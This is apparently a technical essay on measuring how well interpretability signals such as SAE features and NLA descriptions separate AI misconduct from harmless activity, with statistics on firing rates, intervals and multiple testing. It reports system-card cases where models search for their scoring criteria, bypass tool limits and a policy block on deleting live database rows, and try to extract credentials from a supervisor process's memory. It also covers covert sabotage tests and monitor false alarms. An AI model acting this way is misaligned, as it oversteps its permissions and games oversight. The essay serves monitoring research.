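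The pipeline found real misconduct. In one case, a feature for strategic manipulation fired while the model searched the file system for its scoring criteria, which it eventually found. In another, the model could not complete a browser task with its own tools, so it used the application finder to run commands directly. Features for stealthy investigation and for bypassing security were active while it did this. A third case is harder to interpret. The model had to delete some files, but a bug in the training setup had left it without a deletion tool, so it emptied the files instead. A feature for guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing fired as it considered this, although its solution was valid. Anthropic was concerned that rewarding the model for ignoring an implied restriction, while it represented this as wrong, might encourage worse behaviour elsewhere.

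The percentile is the most important step for a comparison with harmless use. Anthropic set each feature's threshold at that feature's own 99th percentile, so every feature exceeds its threshold in about 1% of calibration transcripts, whether it fires constantly or almost never. If the calibration set is harmless and resembles the traffic in question, the benign firing rate is close to 1% by construction, which is not evidence that the guilt feature is rare. The rate in some other group of transcripts could be informative. If the feature exceeded the same threshold in 30% of a set of rule-breaking transcripts, that would be about 30 times the benign rate.

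In its account of the pipeline, Anthropic does not state what the calibration set contained. The calibration transcripts might have been much shorter than those the company monitored. If 1% of 1,000-token transcripts exceed a threshold and each stretch of 1,000 tokens is independent, 9.6% of 10,000-token transcripts exceed it. A small calibration set would also make the threshold imprecise. With 1,000 transcripts, the threshold depends on the ten highest maxima, and the true share of similar transcripts above it could plausibly be from 0.5% to 1.7%.

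The number of features also affects how many transcripts the system flags. Anthropic does not give that number, but 50 independent features, each firing on 1% of ordinary transcripts, would together flag 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%, of them. Related features tend to fire on the same transcripts, so the true figure would probably be lower, and it could fall to 1% if all 50 always fired together. To hold the combined rate at 1% with independent features, Anthropic would have needed to set each threshold at roughly the 99.98th percentile, which only one transcript in a calibration set of 5,000 would exceed.

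A system that decides what people should read can tolerate a high rate of flags, since the later steps discard most of the harmless cases. But those steps also change the firing rate. Suppose a feature flags 100 of 10,000 harmless transcripts and the reviewers discard 90 as reading or fiction. The benign rate for "fired and survived review" is then 0.1%, ten times lower than for "fired". An investigator may use the lower rate only if the incident went through the same review, preferably by people who did not know which transcript came from the incident. Otherwise the reviewers may excuse a passage in an ordinary session that they would treat as evidence of harm in the incident. The last filter also selects for concerning behaviour. A transcript that survives it is more likely to be harmful partly because somebody has already judged what the model did, and that part of the increase is not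 evidence that the feature detects harm.

### Changes in later system cards

Anthropic repeated the procedure for Claude Opus 4.7 later in April 2026, with the same percentile threshold. For Claude Opus 5, it described a different method, which it had already used for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. It collected transcripts that its behavioural monitoring had flagged as concerning. A Claude model acting as an investigator then read NLA descriptions of the activations and looked for places where they conflicted with the model's stated reasoning or went beyond it. Claude grouped the findings into themes, and people reviewed them. Anthropic used the same approach for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 in September.

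In April, transcripts were selected by their internal signals and the behaviour was judged later, but by the summer this order had reversed. Selecting by behaviour first is a sensible way to learn about known misbehaviour, but it supplies no group of harmless transcripts to compare against, and neither analysis of model internals reports how often the same descriptions appear in ordinary transcripts.

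One finding from Anthropic's analysis of Opus 5 shows why the missing rate matters. A policy block stopped the model from deleting rows in a live database. The model considered handing the job back to the user, then applied a workaround without asking. Just before it acted, the NLA descriptions suggested that it believed the user had approved, though the transcript contained no approval. This could be important evidence that the model made an honest mistake. But users of coding tools often approve commands, and NLA descriptions might mention approval before many routine ones. If they did so before half of all permitted deletions, the mention of approval here would be weak evidence of a mistake.

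Some of these descriptions also seem to occur when a model behaves well. In a simulated conversation that lasted many months, an early version of Mythos 5.1 supported a user who had become very dependent on it. It refused to make major decisions for the user and kept recommending friends and a therapist. The NLA still described the exchange at several points as an exercise under evaluation. Anthropic lists good conduct combined with unspoken awareness of a test as a separate theme but gives no rate for it. A rate from this sample would not be a benign firing rate anyway, because the sample consisted of transcripts that monitoring had already flagged.

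A count would also need a rule for what the investigating model should treat as a firing. One mention of a grader among thousands of descriptions is a much weaker result than a mention on every tenth token. A model told to look for discrepancies may also find more of them the longer it searches, so it would need to search the harmless transcripts just as much and under the same instructions.

Anthropic does report a false-alarm rate for a different kind of detector. In SHADE-Arena, a test in which a model has to complete an ordinary task while secretly carrying out a harmful one, a second model monitors the transcript for suspicious behaviour. When the tested model had only the ordinary task, the monitor raised a false alarm about 2% of the time. The company could run its feature thresholds and NLA investigator on similar harmless transcripts, although this would be more expensive.

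### Counting a circuit

Counting circuits is harder, because an attribution graph applies to one output in one prompt. In the rigged calculator example from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the graph contained features for "ends with 91", which would hardly matter in a different sum whose answer is 362. To count how often the same thing happens elsewhere, an investigator first has to restate the circuit in general terms. She might say that features for the end of the answer become active while the model reads the question, and that they influence the reply more than the tool's output does.

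She then has to define its components and connections by specifying which features must fire, above what strength, and how much influence must pass from one to the next. She also has to decide whether a case with four of five components counts. She can then search harmless transcripts for places where the components fire together. This search takes little compute, but it isn't enough, because two features can be active at once without affecting each other. For each match, she needs a new attribution graph to see whether the connections are present. For at least a sample of matches, she should also suppress an early component and check that the later ones weaken.

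The rate at which several features fire together cannot be calculated from their separate rates alone. If three features each fire in 2% of harmless transcripts and are independent, all three fire together in one transcript in 125,000. If they always fire on the same passages, all three fire together in 2% of transcripts. Independence is a particularly bad assumption for features in one circuit, because they influence each other.

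An investigator also has to choose which output to trace. In the permissions episode, she might draw a graph for the line that triggered the workaround. A harmless transcript contains no such line, so she would need a counterpart, perhaps the line in which a script removes its temporary files. If she required all 20 components she took from the original graph to be present, she might find no match anywhere. The benign firing rate would then be zero only because her definition was so detailed, and she might not find the circuit in the next cover-up either.

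### Margins of error for small counts

Even with a fixed counting rule, the observed rate is only an estimate of the rate in all similar traffic. The exact binomial (Clopper–Pearson) interval gives a range of true rates reasonably compatible with the observed count. For a 95% interval, the upper limit is the true rate at which a count at or below the observed one would have a 2.5% probability, and the lower limit is the rate at which a count at or above it would have that probability. The calculation assumes that the cases are independent.

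| Observation | Observed rate | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 50 transcripts | 4% | 0.5% to 14% |
| 7 of 2,700 turns | 0.26% | 0.10% to 0.53% |
| 2 of 1,482 samples | 0.13% | 0.02% to 0.49% |
| 0 of 4,000 samples | 0% | 0% to 0.09% |

The first row is the NLA check for test awareness on ordinary Claude Code transcripts by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, and the second is the similar check on Mythos Preview. The third and fourth rows are rates of behaviour. The third comes from a UK AI Security Institute test, reported by Anthropic, in which Opus 5 actively continued to compromise safety research in two samples. The true rate of this behaviour could be more than three times the observed rate. Anthropic uses a related method, the Wilson interval, for several of its behavioural tests. It usually gives a slightly narrower range, such as 1.1% to 13.5% for 2 cases in 50.

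A count of zero is easy to overinterpret. If the true rate is p, the probability of seeing no firings in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so after n cases without a firing, one can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. (The table has a slightly higher limit for zero, 3.7/n, because a two-sided interval allows only 2.5% at each end.) To claim that a concealment feature fires in fewer than one in 1,000 harmless transcripts, an investigator therefore needs about 3,000 such transcripts without a firing, and to claim a rate below one in a million, she needs about three million.

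The zero in the table comes from a test of whether models can misbehave so rarely that testers would miss it. Anthropic told Mythos Preview to take a certain action, such as naming a variable "foo", 1% of the time. Without any source of randomness, the model never did so in 4,000 samples. The rule of three puts its rate below 0.075%, so it clearly missed the target. When the prompt contained a random string that the model could use to randomize its choice, it took the action twice, compared with 8 times for Claude Opus 4.6 and 19 times for Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic describes Mythos Preview as underperforming both. The gap from 19 is far too large to be chance, but the gap from 8 could be. If Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 had the same true rate, their ten actions would split at least as unevenly as 8 to 2 about 11% of the time. Anthropic also has evidence from the transcripts, where Mythos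 Preview more often abandoned its method when the method called for the action.

The uncertainty in both firing rates carries over to the likelihood ratio. If a signal fires in a of n harmful cases and b of m harmless ones, an approximate 95% interval comes from multiplying and dividing the ratio by

exp(1.96 × √(1/a − 1/n + 1/b − 1/m))

Suppose a signal fires in 9 of 10 harmful cases and 20 of 1,000 harmless ones. The ratio of the two rates is 45, with an interval from about 28 to 73. If the signal fires in 2 of 100 harmless cases, the ratio is still 45, but the interval runs from about 11 to 180. The formula is rough for such small counts, but it shows that the number of harmless firings can affect the width of the interval more than the number of harmless transcripts does. If the signal never fires in the harmless transcripts, the calculated ratio is infinite, and the investigator should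 use the upper limit for the harmless firing rate. With no firings in 300 harmless transcripts, that limit is 1%, so a signal that fires in 90% of harmful cases has a ratio of at least about 90, before allowing for uncertainty in the 90%.

### Cases that are not independent

These formulas are badly misleading if the investigator treats tokens as independent cases. A feature that fires on one token of a passage about passwords will often fire on the next, so the second firing adds little information. Survey statisticians measure this loss of information with the design effect, 1 + (k − 1)ρ, where k is the number of tokens per transcript and ρ is the correlation between tokens in the same transcript. Dividing the number of tokens by the design effect gives the number of independent tokens that would provide the same information.

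A hundred transcripts of 10,000 tokens each contain a million tokens. If the correlation between tokens in the same transcript is only 0.01, the design effect is about 101. The effective sample size is then about 9,900 independent tokens, and the margin of error is ten times wider than if all the tokens were independent. Longer transcripts would hardly help, because at this correlation the effective sample size for a hundred transcripts can't exceed 10,000, however long they are. Doubling the number of transcripts would double the effective sample size.

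The simplest remedy is to count transcripts. An investigator who needs a rate per token or turn can use a bootstrap, in which she repeatedly draws transcripts at random from her data, allowing repeats, and recalculates the rate each time. She has to draw whole transcripts to keep the tokens in each one together. Transcripts can also be related to each other. A hundred sessions from one programmer's project may all contain the same password file, and a training run produces many attempts at each task.

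Anthropic's SHADE-Arena results for Opus 5 illustrate the last problem. The model completed the harmful task unnoticed in roughly 4% to 5% of attempts, averaged over 24 tasks with equal weight. Anthropic notes that the successes were concentrated in a few tasks. A single task in which the model always succeeded would by itself produce a rate of 4.2%. The published error bars come from a bootstrap over attempts, so they estimate how much the rate might change if the model tried the same 24 tasks again. The rate could change considerably more with a different set of tasks. A benign firing rate measured on a handful of projects has the same limitation.

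### A single incident

Small samples affect incident firing rates most. If a signal fired in the only incident available, the observed rate is 1 out of 1, or 100%, and the exact 95% interval runs from 2.5% to 100%. With a benign firing rate of 2%, the likelihood ratio could be anywhere from 1.25 to 50. This interval is valid only if the investigator chose the signal before she examined the incident. If she chose it because it was active in the incident, it was bound to fire, and the observation provides no information about the rate.

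More incidents of the same kind would narrow the margin of error, but they are scarce. An investigator needs roughly 100 incidents to estimate an incident firing rate near 50% to within ten percentage points. Clear cover-ups appear in fewer than one in a million transcripts, so collecting 100 would take over 100 million transcripts from similar models.

Rerunning the incident takes much less effort. A language model chooses each token partly at random, so an investigator can restore the transcript to a point shortly before the harmful action, let the model continue many times, and get different outcomes. Anthropic built one of its tests of destructive behaviour by resampling Claude Code transcripts in this way. Suppose that 40 of 200 reruns end in the harmful action, and that the signal fires in 36 of those 40 and in 120 of the other 160. The rates are 90% and 75%, a ratio of 1.2. The same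 signal might fire in only 2% of ordinary traffic, and comparing the harmful reruns with that traffic would have given a ratio of 45. The reruns show that the signal responds mostly to the situation, which is the same in both groups, and hardly separates the harmful reruns from the others.

The starting point of the reruns affects the result. If the signal had already fired before that point, every rerun includes that firing and the ratio is 1, whatever role the signal played. If the investigator starts much earlier, few reruns may reach the harmful action. She also has to imitate the files, tools and users that the model would have encountered, and a poor imitation can change the model's behaviour.

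The 200 reruns still count as one cluster for the design effect, because they share one prompt, one user and one obstacle. They give a fairly precise estimate of how often the signal fires in this model in this situation, but not in other cover-ups. They also don't separate knowing breaches from honest mistakes, since a model that misread the rule the first time may misread it the same way in all 40 harmful reruns.

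## Selection: strongest examples and features chosen after the incident

The calculations so far assume that the investigator knows what a signal means and only needs to find out how often it fires. But researchers usually name an SAE feature after the few texts that activate it most strongly, and investigators then apply that name to an incident in which the feature may have been only moderately active. Investigators also often choose the feature by looking through everything that was active in the incident. Either kind of selection can make ordinary activity look like evidence.

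### Labels from the strongest examples

A feature's maximally activating examples are the texts in a corpus that activate it most strongly. Templeton and colleagues illustrated their features with excerpts from the 20 highest-ranking texts. Nobody can read examples for millions of features, so researchers often have another language model name the features. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) describe an open-source system for this in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. They recorded where each feature fired in 10 million tokens of web text, then had a language model write a brief label for each feature from 40 short excerpts with the firing tokens marked. At their prices, labelling a million features would cost about $200.

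A second model tested each label by using it to distinguish 100 excerpts on which the feature fired from 100 on which it did not. The firing excerpts came in equal numbers from each tenth of the feature's activations, ranked from weakest to strongest. Labels based only on the strongest examples were concise and specific, and they worked best for ruling out excerpts on which the feature did not fire. But they missed many of the weaker firings, especially in the lowest tenths. Labels based on the whole range did better on weak firings, though some were too broad to be useful. One label in the paper, which begins "Proper nouns and common nouns that refer to people, places, ideas, or concepts", scored 0.68 on this test, where guessing would score about 0.5.

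Paulo and colleagues point out that researchers will not notice the problem if they test a label on the same kind of strong examples they used to write it. Later work has not removed the problem. *A Weight-Based OOC Explanation of SAE Features* (2026) repeats the complaint that labels written by language models are too broad and oversimplified. A LessWrong post, *how a failed experiment broke and fixed my view on feature*, proposes running a feature's top examples through an NLA and writing the label from the resulting descriptions. These descriptions might capture more of what the model was computing than the text alone. However, the method still starts from the strongest examples and would add the NLA's false details.

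### The BERT illusion

A set of top examples can also suggest a meaning that disappears in a different corpus. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) ranked sentences by how strongly they activated neuron 221 in the last layer of BERT, an older Google language model. The top questions from the website Quora were about the meaning of songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and others. The top sentences from Wikipedia began with a date and described events such as a British pilot ramming a German bomber in 1940. The top sentences from novels described characters taking a business card out of a pocket or a document out of a briefcase. A researcher who had used only one of these collections would have formed a clear but mistaken idea of the neuron.

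To find out how common this was, the researchers used 624,712 sentences from four collections. They picked 25 neurons and 33 directions in activation space at random, and took the ten sentences that activated each one most strongly. For comparison, they drew 29 sets of ten sentences at random. Two annotators looked for a shared pattern in each set. They knew which collection the sentences came from, but not whether the set was one of the 29 random ones.

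| Sentences shown | Sets | Both annotators found a pattern | Annotators disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top ten for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% |
| Top ten for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% |
| Ten random sentences | 29 | 14% | 38% |

Each neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns on average across the four collections. Bolukbasi and colleagues give several reasons. BERT places similar sentences close together in its embedding space, so the sentences furthest along any direction tend to be neighbours with something in common. The four collections also occupy different regions of that space, so each supplies different neighbours. Finally, some annotators saw patterns much more readily than others, with one finding 1.6 per direction and another only 0.56.

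Annotators found a pattern about as often for a random direction as for a neuron, so a convincing set of top examples gave almost no evidence that the neuron was special. This is a reason for caution when interpreting a model from top examples, but the results do not carry over directly to SAE features, which researchers developed partly because single neurons respond to unrelated things. BERT also had some directions with a stable meaning, along which particular words became steadily more or less frequent in all four collections.

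The choice of corpus also matters for SAEs. Paulo and colleagues found that 15% of the about 131,000 features in one SAE never fired on their 10 million tokens of web text, while only 1% never fired on a corpus closer to the SAE's training data. If a feature was labelled "concealment" on the basis of novels and web pages, an investigator should therefore collect its top examples from ordinary coding sessions too. If those examples are about private variables and hidden files, the label is a poor guide to what the feature was doing in a coding incident.

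### Specificity at different strengths

Anthropic's researchers have tested how accurate feature labels remain as activation weakens. They call a feature specific if the concept in its label is usually present when the feature fires. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) studied a very small, single-layer language model. One of the model's features responded to Arabic script, which a computer can recognise from the characters, so the researchers could check millions of tokens automatically.

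Arabic script made up only 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature fired. The share was 25% when the feature was barely active and 98% when its strength was above 5. Dividing the odds after a firing by the odds before it gives the likelihood ratios:

| Strength of the feature | Share of firings on Arabic script | Likelihood ratio for Arabic script |
|---|---|---|
| Barely active | 25% | About 260 |
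| Above 5 | 98% | About 38,000 |
| All firings | 81% | About 3,300 |

Even the feature's weakest activations were substantial evidence of Arabic script, although three-quarters of them occurred on other text. Strong activations were nearly 150 times better as evidence. Quoting the overall ratio of 3,300 for a very weak activation would overstate the evidence more than twelvefold. Bricken and colleagues acknowledge that they picked this feature and a few others because these were easy to analyse. Nobody can count appearances of concealment in the same way, because no set of characters identifies it.

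For more abstract features, Templeton and colleagues used a language model's ratings, again choosing features with straightforward meanings. They suggest several reasons why weak activations scored lower. Activation strength may represent the model's confidence that a concept is present, or the feature may respond weakly to related ideas. The SAE may also have separated the concepts imperfectly, or the label may be slightly wrong.

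These explanations would lead an investigator to different conclusions. If strength represents confidence, a moderate reading on a concealment feature might mean that the model partly represented its action as concealment. If the feature responds faintly to related ideas, the same reading might mean that the model was representing privacy. Templeton and colleagues were not too worried about weak activations, since the strongest ones have the most influence on the model's behaviour. That is reasonable for researchers who want to understand a feature in general, but an investigator has to interpret the reading she has, even if it is moderate.

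### A reading from the middle of the range

Suppose a feature labelled "concealment" fires 10 million times in a corpus. The 20 strongest activations are 0.0002% of the total. An investigator divides all 10 million into four bands by strength, takes a random sample from each and has readers judge how many of the texts are about concealment:

| Band | Share of all firings | Share about concealment |
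|---|---|---|
| Top | 1% | 95% |
| Upper | 9% | 60% |
| Middle | 40% | 20% |
| Bottom | 50% | 5% |

The feature fired in the middle band during the incident, but its label came from the top band. The odds that a text is about concealment are 19 to 1 in the top band and 1 to 4 in the middle band. Both odds reflect the same base rate of concealment in the corpus, so the likelihood ratio for a top-band reading is 76 times as large as for a middle-band one. If concealment is rare in the corpus overall, the middle-band reading is still some evidence of concealment, but far weaker evidence than a top-band reading would be.

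To find how often the feature's firings overall are about concealment, she has to weight each band's rate by its share of firings. This gives 0.95% + 5.4% + 8% + 2.5%, or about 17%. The unweighted average is 45%, because it gives the rare top band as much weight as the common bottom one. She could avoid the weighting by drawing 100 firings at random from the whole corpus, but only about one would come from the top band, so it is better to take 100 from each band and weight the results, with a margin of error for each. Paulo and colleagues' method of taking equal numbers from each tenth needs no weighting, because each tenth contains the same number of firings.

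The person or language model that labels a feature should not know about the incident. A labeller who has read that a model designed its workaround to remove itself could easily describe a feature as "destroying evidence" when the examples would equally support "deleting temporary files". The person who decides whether the incident fits the label should not know about the incident either. The investigator could mix the excerpt from the incident with harmless excerpts on which the feature was equally strong, and ask that person to rate how well the label fits each one.

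### Features that miss their own concept

Even a sample from every band contains only texts on which the feature fired, so it cannot show how often the feature fails to fire when the concept is present. That rate matters if an investigator wants to treat the feature's inactivity as evidence of innocence. Templeton and colleagues left this question largely open because it is hard to produce texts about a concept in an unbiased way. They did check that their Golden Gate Bridge feature fired on the opening sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages.

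Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, automated such a test. They define sensitivity as the probability that a feature fires on texts similar to those that activate it. For each feature, they gave a language model 15 activating examples, ten of them among the strongest, and asked it to write ten similar texts. They left out the feature's label because including it in early trials made the new texts less likely to activate the feature. The sensitivity score is the share of new texts on which the feature fired.

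They applied this to an SAE with about a million features for Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. Most of the features they tested did well. But of 1,347 features that scored at least 0.9 on a standard test of interpretability, 82 fired on no more than half of the new texts, and 23 on no more than a fifth. Some texts might have failed to activate a feature because they were poor imitations of its activating examples, so the researchers had people compare texts with those examples without knowing where each text came from. The raters found 79% of the generated texts that had failed to activate the feature indistinguishable from the examples, compared with 83% of texts that did activate it. Poor imitations therefore probably didn't cause most of the failures.

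About 6% of the interpretable features therefore had a sensitivity of 0.5 or lower. The share could be quite different for the features that matter in an incident, because Tian and colleagues tested only features that fired at least 15 times in two million tokens and still fired on shortened texts. These criteria excluded 79% of the features in SAEs of this size, and a feature for a rare kind of deception might well have been among those excluded.

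When a feature has low sensitivity, its failure to fire is weaker evidence against a cover-up. If a feature fires in 95% of cover-ups and 2% of harmless transcripts, its failure to fire has a likelihood ratio of 0.05 ÷ 0.98, or about 0.05, which is considerable evidence against a cover-up. If it fires in only half of cover-ups and the same 2% of harmless transcripts, the ratio is about 0.5, so its failure to fire only halves the odds of a cover-up.

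A larger SAE may make this worse. Average sensitivity was between 0.92 and 0.94 in SAEs with about 65,000 features, but between 0.85 and 0.87 in those with a million. One known cause of low sensitivity is that a narrow feature fires in place of a broad one. For example, a mathematics feature may not fire on a passage about algebra because a separate algebra feature does. In a cover-up, a broad concealment feature could likewise stay inactive while a narrower one fires, such as a feature for falsified log entries. An investigator could check several related features together, but the more she checks, the more likely one is to fire by chance.

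### Searching inside the incident

Suppose an SAE has 65,536 features, and each one exceeds its own threshold in 1% of harmless transcripts. On average, about 655 features will then exceed their thresholds in a harmless transcript. Most will have labels such as file paths or closing brackets, and nobody would mention them in a report. But if 0.5% of the features, or 328, have labels related to deception, manipulation or secrecy, about three of those will exceed their thresholds in an average harmless transcript.

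If the 328 features with worrying labels were independent, 96% of harmless transcripts would contain at least one of them. An investigator who finds one in an incident and reports that it fires in only 1% of harmless transcripts implies a likelihood ratio of up to 100. But she would have reported any of the 328, so her search would succeed in 96% of harmless transcripts and at most 100% of harmful ones. The likelihood ratio for a successful search is therefore at most 1.04. Related features fire together, which would lower the 96% and raise the ratio somewhat. The true ratio depends on how she searched as well as on the feature she found.

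Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, warn that inspecting examples by eye invites cherry-picking, which can be unintentional. Inspection by eye also adds what psychologists call researcher degrees of freedom, the many small decisions about data and analysis that a researcher can make after seeing the results. After an incident, an investigator can choose the layer of the model, the threshold and the stretch of transcript to examine, as well as the features. With five possible stretches and three thresholds, 65,536 features give almost a million combinations. If she looks at only a few of these because they stood out, she has in effect searched many more.

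Selection after the incident does not affect every feature in Anthropic's cover-up analyses equally. If a feature was on the monitoring list for Mythos Preview because of a concept chosen beforehand, the investigators did not pick it because of the incident. A feature that Anthropic added after noticing it in one transcript is equally sound evidence in a new transcript, but less sound in the original one.

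### Corrections for multiple testing

Statisticians call this the multiple testing problem. Their usual starting point is the p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if nothing unusual is going on. An investigator with n harmless transcripts can calculate it for one feature:

p = (1 + number of harmless transcripts in which the feature was at least as strong as in the incident) ÷ (n + 1)

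Researchers often call a result significant if p is below 5%. The Bonferroni correction divides this threshold by the number of tests, which keeps the chance of any false alarm at 5% or less. For 65,536 features, p would have to be at most about one in 1.3 million. Since p cannot be smaller than 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of harmless transcripts, the investigator would need about 1.3 million of them, and the feature would have to be weaker in all of them than in the incident. If she had chosen ten features in advance, she would need only 199 transcripts.

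In smaller collections, it means little that a feature is strongest in the incident. Suppose an investigator adds the incident to 1,000 harmless transcripts. Each of the 65,536 features is strongest in one of these 1,001 transcripts, so the average transcript has the highest value for about 65 features. A typical ordinary session would therefore have dozens of features that are stronger there than in any other transcript, so the investigator could truthfully report the same of a feature in the incident without having found anything unusual.

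The Bonferroni correction is stricter than necessary when features fire together. A practical alternative is to repeat the whole search on harmless transcripts. The investigator gives the incident transcript and 200 harmless ones to analysts who do not know which is which, and asks them to report the most suspicious feature they can find in each. If they find something as suspicious as the incident's feature in 60 of the 200 harmless transcripts, or 30%, the likelihood ratio of such a finding is at most 1 ÷ 0.3, or about 3.3. This method accounts for correlations between features and for the analysts' readiness to see something sinister. Language models could do much of the reading, as they already do in Anthropic's investigations.

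A less strict approach is to accept some false alarms but limit their share, which is called the false discovery rate. If 900 features exceeded their thresholds in an incident when chance alone would produce 655, about 73% would be false alarms. The investigator would have reason to think the transcript was unusual, but not that any particular feature helped make it unusual.

### Knockoffs

*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, the paper that tested features for information about sentiment, used a method called model-X knockoffs to limit the false discovery rate. Its data were 4,096 sentences from film reviews, each marked as favourable or unfavourable, and the activations of a very small language model. Each knockoff had the same average and the same correlations with other features as the original. The paper fitted one statistical model to predict sentiment from the 512 features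 and their 512 knockoffs together. The fitting procedure pushed the weights of unhelpful inputs towards zero. Each feature received a score:

W = |weight of the feature| − |weight of its knockoff|

If a feature adds nothing to the prediction, only chance separates it from its knockoff, and its score is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of strongly negative scores is therefore a fair estimate of how many strongly positive ones are due to luck. To keep the false discovery rate at 10%, the method chooses the lowest threshold t for which

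(1 + number of features with W ≤ −t) ÷ (number of features with W ≥ t) ≤ 0.1

The threshold was 0.158, and 129 features passed. At most 11 can have scored below −0.158, because a twelfth would have raised the fraction above 0.1.

The paper describes the other 75% of features as noise or spurious correlations, which is too strong a claim. When two features carry the same information, this kind of fitting may give most of the weight to one of them, so an informative feature can fail the test because it has a near-duplicate. The guarantee also depends on how well the knockoffs imitate the features. The paper's knockoffs came from a bell-shaped distribution, whereas SAE strengths are never negative and are often exactly zero. The model classified 77.4% of the sentences correctly, but it had been fitted to those same sentences.

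Knockoffs cannot help with a single incident, because the method needs more labelled cases than features. A developer could apply it to several thousand training episodes in which people had already identified the rule-breaking, and afterwards use only the features that passed. The developer would have to choose the candidate features differently, because the paper kept the 512 with the highest average strength, and a feature for something as rare as concealment would probably not be among them.

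### Held-out incidents and random features

An investigator with several incidents can use one to choose the features and the others to test them. Suppose she tests all 655 features that exceeded their thresholds in the first incident, and each has a 1% chance of exceeding its threshold in any other transcript. On average, about 6.6 of them will do so by chance in a second incident, and about 0.07 will do so in both a second and a third. Two held-out incidents are therefore enough to eliminate nearly all the features that passed by chance. Reruns of the first incident would not work as tests, because they repeat the situation in which she found the features.

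However, incidents have more in common than the misconduct. If all three involve a permission error and a long search for a workaround, features for those things will also pass the test. The invented signal that fired in 60% of honest mistakes would have a 22% chance (0.6³) of firing in all three of three honest mistakes. The held-out incidents would show that the signal was not a coincidence, but would do little to distinguish a knowing breach from an honest mistake.

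Random baselines test the investigator's interpretation. Leavitt and Morcos describe an experiment by Adebayo and colleagues on saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly led a neural network to its decision. Many of the maps looked almost the same after the researchers replaced everything the network had learned with random values. The maps had looked plausible because they emphasised edges, which people find meaningful anyway. Labels for SAE features have passed a similar test. When Paulo and colleagues labelled features by their effect on a model's output, the labels scored better than randomly assigned labels and better than labels for features of an SAE with random weights.

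To test her explanation of an incident, the investigator could randomly select a few features that were active at the same moment and are as rarely active in harmless use as the ones she chose. A colleague would then write the best explanation of the incident they can using these random features. If outside readers find it as convincing as the original explanation, the original is mostly a product of the writer's skill.

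### Exploration and lists fixed in advance

These corrections are unnecessary for features that a developer committed to before the incident. To commit to them, the developer would write down which features it will check, their thresholds, the unit of counting and the part of the transcript to examine, and record how often each feature fires in harmless use. If ten features each fire in 1% of harmless transcripts, the chance that at least one fires in a given harmless transcript is at most 10%. The developer should also record each feature's label in advance, because renaming a feature after an incident is another way of choosing it afterwards.

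A list drawn up in advance covers only problems that somebody has already thought of. Investigators often face a kind of failure they have not seen before, and ignoring 65,000 features because they were not on the list would be a mistake. Exploratory searches can also be very productive. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that SAE features revealed unexpected correlations in collections of text more reliably than language models did, and described differences between collections at a half to an eighth of the cost. An exploratory search is a reasonable first step in finding out how a set of incidents differs from ordinary sessions.

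The objection is right about how investigators should look for explanations. Despite their criticism, Leavitt and Morcos regard intuition as essential and want researchers to use it to form hypotheses that a further test could prove wrong. A feature found by browsing the incident can suggest such a hypothesis, but investigators need evidence other than the feature's firing in that incident to test it.

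Often the test does not need the feature. In the training episode where a feature for strategic manipulation fired as the model searched for its scoring criteria, the commands themselves show what the model was looking for, no matter how many features the investigators went through before they found that passage. In the permissions episode, the features are part of the evidence that the model meant to deceive, so the investigators would have to either report how many features they examined and how they chose the ones they named, or show that the same features fire in a new cover-up but not in routine cleanups.

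## Choosing the harmless traffic to compare with

A signal's benign firing rate can vary greatly with the control corpus, the set of harmless cases used to measure it. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (Mohammad and Bayazıt, 2026) tested HERALD, a detector that uses a model's activations to classify a user's request as harmful or safe before the model answers. At each layer, HERALD measures how far the activation extends along a direction that separates harmful requests from safe ones. A small classifier then uses the changes in this value from layer to layer to classify the request.

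The researchers ran HERALD on seven collections of harmless prompts. The table gives its false alarm rates on Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta. The last column is based on an illustrative assumption that the detector catches 90% of harmful requests.

| Harmless prompts | False alarms | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (general instructions) | 5.3% | 17 |
| TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions) | 2.2% | 41 |
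| BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning puzzles) | 0.6% | 150 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 0.4% | 225 |
| GSM8k (school mathematics), Codex (code), MT-Bench (conversation) | 0% | No upper limit |

Mohammad and Bayazıt emphasise the average false-alarm rate, which is 1.2% for this model. But it gives each collection the same weight, and no real service receives that mixture. If a service's users mostly sent requests like those in Alpaca, about one harmless request in 19 would set off the detector, while a service for mathematics tutoring might never have a false alarm.

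### What each corpus can answer

An episode from Anthropic's card for Mythos Preview illustrates the choice. A user asked an early version of the model to fix a bug and push a signed commit (a code change with a cryptographic signature). The model reported that it had no signing credentials, and the user replied, "But you did it before!" The model searched the file system for tokens, then tried to extract them from the live memory of the process that supervised it. A feature for security risks and data leaks fired when the model first inspected the running processes, and fired more strongly during the memory scan. A feature for unsafe or risky code peaked when the model suggested tools that can dump a program's memory. Anthropic found no clear evidence that the model knew its actions were wrong, but concluded that it had some awareness that they might be unsafe or cross a boundary.

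An investigator who wanted to test that conclusion could start with pretraining text, the web pages and books from which models first learn. It is plentiful, and researchers already use it to find and label features. A feature's firing rate on this text shows how rare the feature is in written language generally. But hardly any web pages involve reading a process's memory, and the model is only reading the pages, so the investigator could learn little about the episode from a low rate.

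Public chat logs are closer to real use. WildChat contains about a million conversations with ChatGPT, from users who agreed to share them in return for free access. LMSYS-Chat-1M contains a million conversations with 25 models from a public website. Outside researchers can use these logs to check whether a signal fires in ordinary conversation, and others can repeat the measurement. However, few of the conversations involve an agent working with tools, and some contain harmful requests that the investigator would have to remove.

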